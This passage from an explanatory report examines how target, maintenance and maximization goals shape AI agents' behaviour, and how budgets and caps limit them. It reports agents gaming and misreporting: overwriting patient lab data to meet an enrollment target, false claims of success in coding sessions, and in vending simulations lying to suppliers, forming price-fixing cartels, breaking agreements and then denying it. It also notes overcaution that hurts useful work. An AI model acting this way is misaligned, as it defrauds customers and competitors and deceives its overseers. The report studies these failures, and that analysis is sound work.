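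Another result from MemeEconomy counts against the explanation that the models were trying to survive. The same three models picked harmful memes 9.1 points more often when they advised a client under the same pressure than when they posted for themselves. Harmful memes were also a poor way to earn more, since the best harmful meme earned about half as much on average as the best funny one, after allowing for removals. The shop example above explains why an unreachable target rewards cheating, but it doesn't explain why these models chose harmful memes that earned less.

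The experiment also uses the word "harmful" broadly. When the researchers sorted 380 of these choices by hand, they judged 152 genuinely harmful and 228 merely edgy.

Softer wording doesn't help much when honest work falls short of the target. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 scenarios in which a performance target conflicts with legal, ethical or safety rules. In one, an agent has to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. Another 25 have a lab result of 10.5, just above the cutoff of 10.0. The model Minimax M2.7 labeled these results probable data entry errors and overwrote all 25.

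Li and colleagues tested agents on two versions of each scenario, one that demands the outcome and one that only makes clear how much depends on it. Across the 473 pairs of runs they could compare, agents committed serious violations in 34% of runs with the demand and 29% of runs without it.

An unreachable target with a penalty for missing it looks riskier than a plain request to maximize. This judgment is tentative because none of these studies compares a reachable target, an unreachable one and an open-ended goal with everything else held equal. Still, it suggests that an owner who sets a target can take the easy precaution of telling the agent to report a shortfall if honest work won't reach it, and of leaving out the threat of a penalty.

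### Agents that run vending machines

CoffeeBench's clean result under plain profit seeking doesn't hold everywhere. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a benchmark in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, setting prices, ordering stock and negotiating with suppliers who may be hostile. Andon Labs, the testing company that made the benchmark, also runs an "Arena" version where several agents compete at one location.

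Agents in these simulations have often behaved badly when neither a target nor a threat of replacement was the obvious cause. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. The model also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied doing so. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price, and planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In other business simulations at Andon Labs, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

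In a simulation in the summer of 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines in San Francisco. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. It also broke 11 agreements, according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026).

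Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) reports that Harvard Business School researchers also found a "broad pattern" of misconduct among agents that had to maximize a simulated vending business's profit for a year.

These results conflict with CoffeeBench less than they seem to. CoffeeBench's evidence of good conduct is mainly that the rival roasters left each other alone, whereas Andon Labs also counts lies that agents told suppliers while haggling. The published accounts of Vending-Bench don't include matched runs in which the agent had a modest goal, such as covering its costs, so they show that agents with an open-ended profit goal sometimes lie and collude, but not how much of this comes from the goal.

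Real shops have produced less dramatic results. In Project Vend, which Anthropic and Andon Labs began in mid-2025, Claude ran a small shop in a San Francisco office. According to IntuitionLabs, the shop was unprofitable in its first phase and did better in the second, after several simultaneous changes. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven real vending machines whose agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers. The machines were in the offices of AI companies and closely related businesses, where customers could send requests over Slack and people did the restocking. Agents in this position have friendly customers, little money at stake and no nearby competitor with which to form a cartel.

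### How well do simulations predict real conduct?

The violation rates in these benchmarks are poor estimates of how often a deployed agent would misbehave. The designers build in a conflict between the goal and the rules, and often a loophole, which wouldn't be present on most days of ordinary work. Li and colleagues say their benchmark can't estimate how often incidents happen in deployment. As a rough comparison, Zhang's study of real coding sessions found serious misrepresentation of success in about 2% of them, while most models in Li and colleagues' tests committed violations in at least 25% of runs.

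Small changes in setting also greatly change how often models commit violations. Two of Li and colleagues' scenarios involve nearly the same work, checking whether experimental data meet a statistical threshold and writing a report. Models committed violations in 66.7% of runs when the report was for a journal submission and in 4.5% when it was for a grant renewal. An owner therefore can't assume that an agent that behaved well in a simulated coffee business will behave well in a mug shop.

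Tests could also understate misbehavior, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than it would at work. Okamoto and colleagues placed their purchasing agent in an ordinary-looking Slack conversation to reduce this problem. Real deployments can also last for months and involve loopholes that no test designer thought of.

Simulations are more useful for comparing instructions, because they test each prompt in the same situation. The finding that a threat of elimination increases harmful choices is more likely to hold in real work than the figure of 9.2 points.

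### Do newer models behave better?

Newer models do not reliably commit fewer violations than their predecessors. In the revised version of their benchmark, Li and colleagues compared models from nine product families with their predecessors on the same scenarios. The violation rate fell in five families and rose in four. Only two of the changes were too large to attribute to chance, and both were increases, from 40.0% to 62.8% for Grok and from 6.3% to 21.2% for GPT. Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in 80 runs.

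Andon Labs also found that Anthropic's models did not improve steadily. The deceptive negotiating seen in earlier versions had largely disappeared in Claude Opus 4.8 but returned in Fable 5. Andon Labs compares Fable 5's behavior to that of Opus 4.7, which had a perfect record in Li and colleagues' scenarios. A perfect record on one benchmark therefore doesn't rule out misconduct on another.

A better safety score can also come from too much caution. In Simhi and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4 avoided harm to people in 96% of dilemmas. When the only harm was to cheap, replaceable objects, it chose the option that met its goal 13% of the time. An agent this cautious would be unlikely to defraud anyone, but it might not run the shop well.

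## Can deadlines, budgets and caps make maximization a bounded task?

An owner who wants as much revenue as possible can still give an agent a task that ends. The owner can replace the maximum with a threshold, or keep the maximum and add a *cap*, a fixed limit on the time, money, computation or number of attempts the agent may use. The owner can also set both a threshold and a cap.

### Thresholds, caps and both together

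Anthropic's Lighthouse example asks for a homepage score of 90 or above and tells the agent to stop after five tries. Suppose the page starts at 70. In an easy case, the five tries bring the score to 78, 84, 88, 91 and 93. In a hard case, a slow payment script that the agent can't change limits the score, and the results are 76, 80, 82, 82 and 82.

| Instruction | Easy case | Hard case |
|---|---|---|
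| Reach 90 | Stops after the fourth try, at 91 | Keeps trying unless someone or something judges 90 impossible |
| Get the highest score you can in five tries | Stops after the fifth try, at 93 | Stops after the fifth try, at 82 |
| Reach 90, but stop after five tries | Stops after the fourth try, at 91 | Stops after the fifth try, at 82, and has missed the target |

The instruction with only a cap is still a maximization goal. For five tries, the agent has a reason to do anything that raises the score, including deleting the product photographs. The threshold removes the reason to go past 90, and the cap prevents an endless search when 90 is out of reach. The cap also allows the agent to fall short, which matters because unreachable targets have led some agents to cheat.

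To set a threshold, the owner has to know how much is enough. That is fairly easy for a web page, and one of OpenAI's sample goals is to make a home page usable in less than a second. It is harder for revenue, because the owner may have no idea what an advertising campaign could bring in. A cap is easier to choose in that case, since the owner knows how much money the shop can afford to lose. In another OpenAI example, the agent improves a set of prompts until they reach a target score, but it also stops if further changes would need guidance from the people responsible for the product.

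### A limit on average or a limit every time

Suppose the online shop gives an agent $500 and until Friday to sell as many mugs as it can through advertising. Let R be the sales revenue, C the amount spent and B the limit, here $500. E stands for the expected value, or probability-weighted average. The task could be either of these:

maximize E[R], subject to E[C] ≤ B

maximize E[R], subject to C ≤ B in every possible outcome

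The first version limits average spending, and the second limits what the agent can spend in any week, however unusual. They can favor different plans. Suppose the agent can buy one of two campaigns:

- A fixed-price campaign costs exactly $500 and brings in $2.50 of sales per dollar.
- A pay-per-click campaign brings in $3 per dollar. It costs $200 in a quiet week and $800 in a busy one, and the two are equally likely.

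The pay-per-click campaign costs $500 on average, so the first version allows it. Its sales average $1,500, compared with $1,250 for the fixed-price campaign. Under the second version, the pay-per-click campaign has to shut off in a busy week when spending reaches $500. This lowers its average spending to $350 and its average sales to $1,050, so the agent should buy the fixed-price campaign.

An average limit makes sense for a company that runs hundreds of campaigns, because expensive and cheap weeks roughly cancel out. It works poorly for an owner with only $500 in the account. It is also hard to check, since a single $800 bill doesn't prove that the agent broke the limit.

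### What $500 and a Friday deadline leave open

If the limit holds every time, the shop can lose at most $500 in advertising fees. If the campaign really ends on Friday, nobody sees its paid advertisements after that. These guarantees are useful, but they cover only money and time.

The limit doesn't control how much harm the agent can do with each dollar. If a thousand views cost $5, $500 buys 100,000 views for an advertisement, whether it falsely claims that the mugs are safe for babies to chew or honestly describes their color. Some harmful methods cost almost nothing, such as posting fake reviews or emailing every past customer each hour. A tight budget can even make these methods more attractive, because the agent needs sales that don't use up its $500.

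Some effects outlast the deadline. The agent might advertise a code that gives half off every order and never expires. If the shop sells 20 mugs a week at $10 each and every customer uses the code, it would lose $100 a week, none of which would count as advertising spending. The agent could also sign up for a marketing service that is free until Friday and costs $99 a month afterwards, or start a second program that keeps posting.

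The deadline itself can encourage this. If the owner judges the agent by the revenue recorded on Friday night, mugs that customers return on Monday still count as sales. The owner can reduce the problem by ending the agent's access on Friday but measuring the result two weeks later, after refunds. The owner should also require the agent to list everything it has started or promised, and check the list against the shop's accounts.

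Renewal weakens the cap further. If the owner gives the agent another $500 every Monday, it may spend $26,000 in a year without breaking the weekly limit. If each weekly campaign has a 2% chance of causing a serious complaint, independent of the others, the chance of at least one in a year is about 65%. If unspent money lapses on Friday, the agent also has a reason to spend the last $80 on poor advertisements.

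A yearly limit alongside the weekly one would fix the first of these problems. Having a person approve each renewal would help with all of them, though after 20 uneventful weeks that person could start approving renewals without checking them.

### Error budgets

Engineers who run online services use a renewable cap that limits failure instead of spending. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* defines a service's *error budget* as one minus its availability target. A target of 99.9% gives a budget of about 43 minutes of downtime a month. The team may use it for anything, such as releasing new features quickly, as long as it stays within the budget.

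A maintenance goal can have a ceiling. In Google's *Embracing Risk*, engineers treat an availability target as "both a minimum and a maximum." They want to beat it only slightly, because further effort could go into adding features or reducing costs instead. Each step in reliability may cost 100 times as much as the last, and users may not notice the difference. Someone whose phone works 99% of the time can't tell whether a service works 99.99% or 99.999% of the time.

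The shop can use Google's method for valuing an improvement in availability. If every request is worth the same, going from 99.9% to 99.99% availability adds 0.09% to revenue, or $54 a month for a shop that takes $60,000 a month. A spare server at $100 a month isn't worth buying for this purpose, and an agent that has kept the checkout within its budget has no grounds for spending the money. Without the budget, the goal "keep the checkout available" would justify buying that server and then another one.

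The budget also settles a dispute between Google's developers, who have an incentive to release code quickly, and its reliability engineers, who have an incentive to resist change. Google found that the balance could depend on who negotiated better, so it wanted a measure both sides had agreed on in advance. A shop owner may face the same conflict between one agent that adds features and another that looks after the checkout.

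Too much availability can do harm when other systems depend on a service. Google Cloud explains that customers who have seen six months without an outage may build their businesses on the assumption that there will never be one. Google therefore occasionally takes some of its services down on purpose. Google's *Service Level Objectives* gives the example of Chubby, an internal service that its users had come to rely on too heavily. A perfect month wouldn't harm people buying mugs, so the shop's ceiling should limit the agent's effort, not the uptime. An agent with 38 minutes of allowed downtime left on April 29 shouldn't switch off the checkout to use them up.

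A count of minutes treats all downtime alike, but forty-three minutes on the busiest evening of December would cost the shop more than a minute and a half of downtime each night. Shutting a service down is also sometimes the right response to a failure. Google gives the example of a contacts application that shows one user's private contacts to another, where the whole service should be taken down while engineers fix it. An agent that guards its error budget too closely might leave a checkout running even though the checkout is showing customers each other's addresses, so the owner needs a separate rule for such cases.

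A team that keeps exceeding its downtime budget may have the wrong target. Google Cloud (2018) considers a service that is allowed 43 minutes of downtime a month but is down for 50 to 60, and asks how much this matters to users. If they don't mind, the team can lower the target. When an agent does the work, the owner should keep that decision, because the agent could otherwise avoid missing its target by lowering it.

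### Which limits do current agents enforce?

A cap restricts an agent only if something outside the model stops the work. Several limits in current products are just requests to the model.

The "stop after 5 tries" limit in Anthropic's Lighthouse example depends on an evaluator's judgment rather than a counter. Anthropic explains that when a user puts a turn or time limit in a `/goal` condition, Claude reports its progress against the limit, and the evaluator judges from the conversation whether Claude has reached it.

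Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a token limit that is "a soft hint, not a hard cap." (Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and providers charge by the token.) The model sees a countdown of its remaining tokens and uses it to pace itself, so that it can summarize its findings instead of breaking off mid-action, but it may still exceed the limit. A separate setting cuts off the model's output, but it applies to each request, and one task can take many requests.

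Codex's goal mode works similarly. When a goal uses up its token budget, the software inserts an instruction to wrap up, and the agent writes a progress summary before it stops. According to *Goal Mode* (Vaughan, 2026), a fast model can overshoot the budget before that instruction arrives. Only the user can raise the budget.

Developers who build their own agents can set firmer limits. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* lists a maximum number of turns and a maximum cost in dollars, and the software ends the run when the agent reaches either one. The cost limit includes spending by helper agents. Once it is reached, the main agent can't start new helpers, and the software stops any still running in the background. Both limits are off by default. A turn limit can cut off useful work. In Anthropic's example of a simple repair, the agent runs the tests in the first turn, reads two files in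 the second, and edits one of them in the third, so a limit of two turns would end the run just before the edit.

OpenAI's *Running agents* describes a turn limit that raises an error when an agent exceeds it. The developer can replace the error with a prepared reply, such as a statement that the agent couldn't finish within the limit. The owner then learns that the task is incomplete without having to infer it from a half-written report.

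*Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) demonstrates an enforced spending limit on a research agent told to keep going until it was confident that its market report was complete. With the limit set at 10 cents, the agent made 11 tool calls and wrote nothing before the software paused it at 12 cents. It exceeded the limit because the software checks the total only between requests, so the request that crosses the limit still finishes. Avilla then raised the limit to $5, and the agent resumed where it had left off and finished the report at a total cost of $1.83. Without the limit, the agent would probably have stopped at about the same point, but nobody could have known that beforehand.

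Codex has also been getting a firmer limit, which was in test releases in August 2026. *Codex CLI Rollout Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a single budget that the main agent and all its helpers share. By default, each token the models write counts in full and each new token they read counts as a tenth of a token, so a team that writes 20,000 tokens and reads 300,000 new ones uses 50,000 of its budget. When the budget reaches zero, each agent finishes its current response and then stops, so a team of five can overshoot by five responses.

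Codex also limits how many agents a run can create. By default, up to six can be open at once, and a helper can't start helpers of its own, according to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*. These settings don't cover ordinary programs, so one that an agent installs on the shop's server could keep running after every agent has stopped.

Docker's *Budget* covers money, tokens and working time in one tool. A run stops when it crosses any limit the developer has set. If the developer sets none, the run has no budget. The time limit counts only the time agents spend working, so an agent with a ten-hour limit could stay in use for weeks. To enforce a Friday deadline, the owner needs a control tied to the calendar, such as a password that expires.

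Most of these allowances can start again, which creates the same problem as the $500 that comes back every Monday.

| Limit | What starts a new allowance |
|---|---|
| Turn or time clause in Claude Code's `/goal` | Resuming the session, which resets the turn count and timer |
| Claude task budget | A new message from the user, even just "Continue" |
| Maximum turns for agents built with Anthropic's software | A message that was waiting when the limit ended the turn |
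| Codex's shared token budget | Resuming the run |
| Docker's budgets | A new session, or a restart of the server |
| Seven-day expiry of Claude Code's `/loop` | Creating the recurring job again |

Some resets are sensible, since a user who types "Continue" has presumably decided that the agent should do more, but automatic resets are dangerous. Docker keeps its counters in memory and loses them in a restart, even if the conversation continues. A script that restarts a crashed agent could therefore give it a new budget each time. Avilla advises combining a session limit with organization-wide spending limits, which a restart wouldn't reset.

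The dollar limits described here apply to the cost of running the model, not to the agent's purchases. An agent could buy $5,000 of advertisements while using less than $2 of computing. The shop's owner therefore has to limit payments directly, for example with a prepaid card that holds $500 and that the agent can't top up. The card would decline any charge above its balance, whatever the agent had concluded about its goal. The agent could still accept an invoice that the shop has to pay later, so it also shouldn't have authority to sign contracts.

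### Agents limited to one episode

All these caps restrict an agent from the outside, whereas one theoretical design is meant to remove the agent's reason to want anything beyond its allotted time. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), by Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter, describes an agent that maximizes reward without any threshold, but only within the current *episode*, a fixed number of steps.

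The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The two exchange messages, and the operator enters rewards. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends. The agent might persuade the operator to go out and buy it more servers, but the episode would end before the operator bought them, so they couldn't add to its reward. The agent therefore lacks the usual instrumental incentive to acquire money and power in the outside world.

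The agent still has to learn this, because it works out from experience where its rewards come from. Suppose it considers two explanations. Its reward could be the number the operator enters, or it could be the number the computer's records show later, after people outside have had a chance to change them. As long as nobody alters the records, both explanations fit the evidence equally well. But an agent that acted on the second would have a reason to get someone outside to alter the records.

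Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter deal with this by making the agent favor explanations that need less memory. They assume that the second kind of explanation needs more, because it has to represent events outside the room. If so, a strong enough preference for low memory use makes it very likely that the agent eventually settles on an explanation in which the outside world doesn't matter. A follow-up, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), develops the same approach.

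The proof also assumes that the correct explanation is among those the agent considers, and that the room blocks every influence between the agent and the outside world until the episode ends. The result holds only in the long run, so it doesn't guarantee safe behavior in early episodes. The agent also compares far more explanations than any real computer could, so no company could build it.

The advertising agent has a deadline but no sealed room. It affects customers all week, and the resulting sales come in before Friday, so it has a strong reason to influence the outside world. The owner could move closer to the theoretical design by having the agent only draft a campaign, then judging the draft before anyone runs it. The agent would then have nothing to gain from fake reviews or extra servers. But sales would come only after the owner had judged the draft, so the owner would have to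 rely on whether the plan looked good. If the owner missed a false claim in the draft, the claim would still reach 100,000 views.

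## Which kind of goal makes up most valuable work?

An owner can often turn an open-ended aim into a task with an end, but that doesn't show how much valuable work has an end to begin with. The answer depends partly on how one measures work. Suppose the online shop's staff earn $20 an hour, the owner's time is worth $100 an hour, and a month's work looks like this:

| Work | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
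| One-off jobs, such as the March report (staff) | 10 | $200 |
| Keeping the stock, deliveries and checkout in order (staff) | 60 | $1,200 |
| Deciding which mugs to sell next (owner) | 5 | $500 |

Upkeep accounts for 80% of the hours and 63% of the cost, while deciding what to sell accounts for 7% of the hours and 26% of the cost.

Value is harder to divide among the kinds of goal. The shop would have lost all $60,000 of its sales if the checkout had failed all month, and it might have lost $20,000 if the owner had chosen worse mugs. Crediting each activity with the sales that depend on it gives $80,000, more than the shop took in. Official figures for value added cover whole businesses and industries, so they don't show how much came from work on each kind of goal.

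AI usage is easier to count because developers can analyze their users' sessions. But usage shows only what people delegate to AI now, which depends on what agents can do and what the products allow.

No published dataset appears to sort work into achievement, maintenance and maximization goals by any of these measures. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) comes fairly close in method because it weights job tasks by working hours, but it sorts them by whether robots or language models can do them. It finds that about 80% of working time goes to tasks that one or the other can do. A researcher could sort the same tasks by kind of goal, though the result would depend heavily on the sorting rule.

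### Twenty tasks of a network administrator

O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, describes each job as a list of tasks. Virginia Career VIEW's *Network and Computer Systems Administrators* reproduces the 20 tasks for that occupation. Thirteen of them are fairly easy to sort by their wording alone.

| Kind | Tasks, shortened |
|---|---|
| Achievement (7) | Design, configure and test systems; install software and load tapes, disks and printer paper; discuss solutions to existing problems with users; train people; work out system requirements from customers' needs; arrange purchases; diagnose and fix faults |
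| Maintenance (6) | Maintain and administer networks; watch performance from a master console; monitor whether the network needs adjusting; keep logs; keep spare parts in stock; configure, monitor and maintain email or virus protection |
| Maximization (0) | None |

The other seven change category depending on whether one looks at a single piece of work or at its purpose.

| Task, shortened | A single piece of work | Its purpose |
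|---|---|---|
| Back up data and recover from disasters | Achievement: tonight's backup is complete | Maintenance: a recent copy always exists |
| Plan and implement security measures | Achievement: the new firewall works | Maintenance: the data stays safe |
| Start up and shut down the network, and keep records | Achievement: the network is on | Maintenance: the network is on whenever people need it |
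| Analyze equipment records to see what needs repair | Achievement: a decision about one machine | Maintenance: the equipment keeps working |
| Set up and support voice services | Achievement: the phones are installed | Maintenance: the phones keep working |
| Recommend changes that improve the network | Achievement: a written recommendation | Maximization: the network could always be better |
| Research new technologies, and introduce or recommend them | Achievement: a report on one product | Maximization: there is always something better to find |

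The totals for this job depend on how its goals are sorted. Sorting these seven by the individual piece of work gives 14 achievement goals, six maintenance goals and no maximization goals. Sorting them by purpose gives seven achievement, 11 maintenance and two maximization goals. Fixing faults and discussing them with users are also done to keep the network running, so a stricter reading by purpose would give five, 13 and two.

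The count also gives loading printer paper the same weight as administering the whole network. A researcher could weight the tasks using O*NET's ratings of importance and frequency, but that wouldn't resolve the ambiguity. Upkeep is also unusually central to this occupation. The official summary in O*NET OnLine's *Network and Computer Systems Administrators* includes monitoring systems, verifying that servers are available and checking that backups have finished. A graphic designer's task list would probably contain many more deliverables.

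The choice of job list also affects the answer. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) rejected O*NET for classifying freelance projects because it describes the broad, ongoing responsibilities of long-term workers. They instead used categories from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, because these suit self-contained projects better. A researcher who starts from O*NET will therefore tend to find more maintenance goals than one who starts from Upwork.

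### Benchmarks made of deliverables

The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 freelance projects, such as animating a pair of earbuds or planning the furniture in an apartment. Each has a brief, the files needed for the job, and the work a professional produced. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators compare an agent's result with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

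When the benchmark appeared in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to this standard. By July 2026 the best agent, Claude Fable 5, completed 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Part of that gain may come from better software around the model. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November, in a comparison published by Anthropic.

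OpenAI's benchmark, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), covers more ordinary office work. It includes 44 occupations, mostly digital, from the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. People in these occupations together earn $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, which take an expert seven hours on average. Other professionals then compared the models' results with those of human experts, without being told which came from a model. In 2025, the best of seven models, all now old, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons on a subset of 220 tasks.

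Every task in these benchmarks is an achievement goal, since the agent is finished once it hands over a file. The scores show that agents have become much better at such goals in the past year, but not how much of the economy's work takes this form. The occupations in GDPval account for a lot of pay, and a $500 accounting task is evidence that accountants produce deliverables, but the benchmark doesn't measure the rest of their work.

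### Why finished work is overrepresented

Benchmarks favor work that an agent can finish and a grader can judge. Mazeika and colleagues state this in their rules for choosing categories of work, which exclude categories where most jobs are open-ended, long-term roles. They also excluded work that takes time to evaluate, such as search engine optimization, where a website's owner has to wait to see whether more visitors arrive. Other rules excluded work that requires a team, conversations with the client or access to the client's live services.

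These rules are sensible for a standardized test, but they remove much of the maintenance and maximization work, including customer service, community management and most marketing categories. None of the final 240 projects comes from network and system administration, which is also an Upwork category.

This effect can be large. Suppose work is half achievement and half maintenance, and a benchmark's designers can use 80% of the achievement tasks but only 10% of the maintenance tasks. Achievement tasks would then make up 89% of the benchmark (0.40 out of 0.45), even though they are only half of the work.

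The freelance market has probably done some of this filtering already. A client can easily hire a stranger to design a logo from a written brief, but is more likely to have an employee look after the brand for the next five years.

For similar reasons, GDPval excludes work that depends on extensive unwritten knowledge or on communication between people, and its tasks come with all the necessary context. Patwardhan and colleagues note that in real life it often takes effort to figure out what to work on, and they found that models did worse when given less context. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) concludes that even high scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index would not imply the automation of whole digital professions.

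The US Government Accountability Office, however, has reported for years that federal agencies spend about 80% of their IT budgets on operating and maintaining existing systems. The share could be much lower outside the US government, which has many old systems. That spending also covers many jobs that end, such as fixing a bug or replacing a server, so the figure doesn't measure how many individual tasks have maintenance goals.

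### What people hand to Claude

Usage data look more like the benchmarks. For a June report, Anthropic (2026) used a classifier to label the main output of conversations in its chat and Cowork products, and found an output in 93% of them. The most common were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). In conversations about work, documents and reports were the most common, at 20%.

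This suggests that people mostly use Claude for tasks that end, but the method makes that result likely. The classifier looks for an output within one conversation, while a maintenance goal can extend over hundreds. If the shop's owner asks about a checkout error every few days, the data would contain many explanations and no sign that the owner is using Claude to keep the checkout running.

Feeding a household is a maintenance goal, and people delegate it to Claude one dinner at a time. They ask for recipes 2.3 times as often at 6 p.m. as they do on average.

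People are also delegating larger pieces of work. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index*, the share of conversations in which users handed over a complete task rose from 27% to 39% in 2025. The June 2026 report found that the median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produces one has a single user prompt. Handing over a whole article gives the agent more discretion, but the goal still ends when the article is done.

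### Standing agents in 2026

Developers now sell agents that keep a responsibility after finishing a task. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* presented Dots in September 2026 as "always-on agents." In December, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* described them as personal assistants that can take on "ongoing responsibilities." The examples include all three kinds of goal:

- A dot can notice that a television the user recently bought is now $300 cheaper, and start a refund request once the user approves. The refund is an achievement goal, though noticing the price requires the dot to keep watching.
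- It can catch an unexpected rise in an internet bill and look for a better deal. Keeping the bill from creeping up is a maintenance goal.
- It can help build a website for a small business, then keep looking for leads as the business grows. No number of leads completes that job.

ChatGPT's scheduled tasks fall into similar categories. They can perform an action once, repeat it on a schedule or after an event, or monitor something for changes, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*.

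Anthropic's team agent, Claude Tag, works in the messaging program Slack. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) says that the agent remembers what it learns in a channel and can schedule tasks for itself. If the user's organization turns on an "ambient" setting, the agent also follows up on unresolved discussions that have gone quiet, without being asked each time.

*How Anthropic employees use Claude Tag* (Todorova, 2026) describes a standing arrangement in the company's legal team. Marketing staff post each new document in a channel, where Claude checks it for problems such as unsupported claims. Claude works through these with the person who posted the document and calls in a lawyer for anything that needs legal approval. When Claude flagged some facts it could have checked itself, a lawyer told it to verify such facts in future, and Claude added this to its lasting instructions.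 Every Friday, Claude reviews the week's feedback from the lawyers and proposes changes to those instructions, which the lawyer must approve.

Each document review in this channel is an achievement goal. Together, the reviews serve the maintenance goal of ensuring that nothing misleading goes out. Todorova reports that a review now takes 30 minutes instead of a day or longer, though this is one team's experience in an article promoting the product. The article's other main examples are also tasks that end: a two-page document for customers, a list of people who had requested a feature, and a summary of one week's product problems.

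It is hard to tell how much ongoing work people have given to such agents. Anthropic says that its internal version of Claude Tag creates 65% of its product team's code, but that figure doesn't separate single requests from standing duties. Wider access to Dots isn't good evidence either, because a subscriber could use one only to book a restaurant. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, OpenAI's own test of everyday agent work, LifeVal, uses tasks like booking classes, ordering groceries and unsubscribing from email lists. Most of these have a clear end, so the bias toward finished work may extend to tests of standing agents.

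Cost has also held standing agents back. An agent with an achievement goal stops using computing power when it finishes, but one that watches for changes keeps using it even when nothing happens. OpenAI at first offered Dots only to people paying at least $100 a month, and one of its executives called Dots' abilities "compute-heavy." Forlini reports that the company extended Dots to its $20 plan after making its models more efficient. One newer model costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on the harder everyday tasks. If prices keep falling, more maintenance work will be worth delegating, and today's usage data will understate how much of it people want to delegate.

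### Who decides what to do next?

A firm may want as much profit as it can get, but few people in it have "maximize profit" as a task. Staff at the mug shop photograph products, pay suppliers and restock shelves. The administrator's task list has no clear maximization goal, and the two tasks that come closest both produce recommendations, which somebody can finish writing. On this reading, open-ended goals belong to owners and managers, who pursue them through finite and recurring tasks. An owner could then delegate nearly all of the work without telling an agent to maximize anything. The pricing algorithms at petrol stations are an exception, but each controls only a price.

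The opposing view is that this division leaves out the most valuable part of work, which is deciding what to do. Somebody has to decide that the shop needs new photographs more than a new supplier, and no test can show that this was the best use of the week. Anthropic's June report offers some support for this view. Anthropic asked about 9,700 Claude users what AI would never be able to do and why, and the most common answers were that AI lacks the judgment, awareness of context and situational reasoning that the work requires. Managers made up 23% of the respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions, which suggests that managers mostly use Claude for other tasks.

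This evidence is fairly weak. The respondents were regular Claude users rather than a sample of all workers, and people may overrate the parts of their jobs they find hardest to explain. High pay for judgment would be better evidence, but managers' pay also reflects responsibility, bargaining power and the number of people they supervise.

An owner can also include part of the judgment in a finite task, such as "recommend our next three mug designs by Friday." The agent's work ends on Friday, but the owner's choices about whether to accept the advice and what to ask for next remain open-ended.

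Achievement goals are clearly the most common kind in the work people now delegate to AI. Maintenance probably makes up a much larger share of all work than benchmarks and usage data suggest, especially when measured in hours. Maximization seems rare as a task in its own right, and its share of value depends on how much the choice of tasks matters.

That share could change as agents get cheaper. Suppose the shop has ten possible projects, each of which takes an agent a week. One would add $10,000 in profit and the other nine $500 each. If the owner can afford only one project, choosing at random adds $1,450 on average and choosing well adds $10,000, so good judgment is worth $8,550. If the owner can afford all ten, they add $14,500 and the owner doesn't need to choose among them. Judgment would still matter when projects conflict, since the shop can have only one home page and customers will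 read only a limited number of emails.
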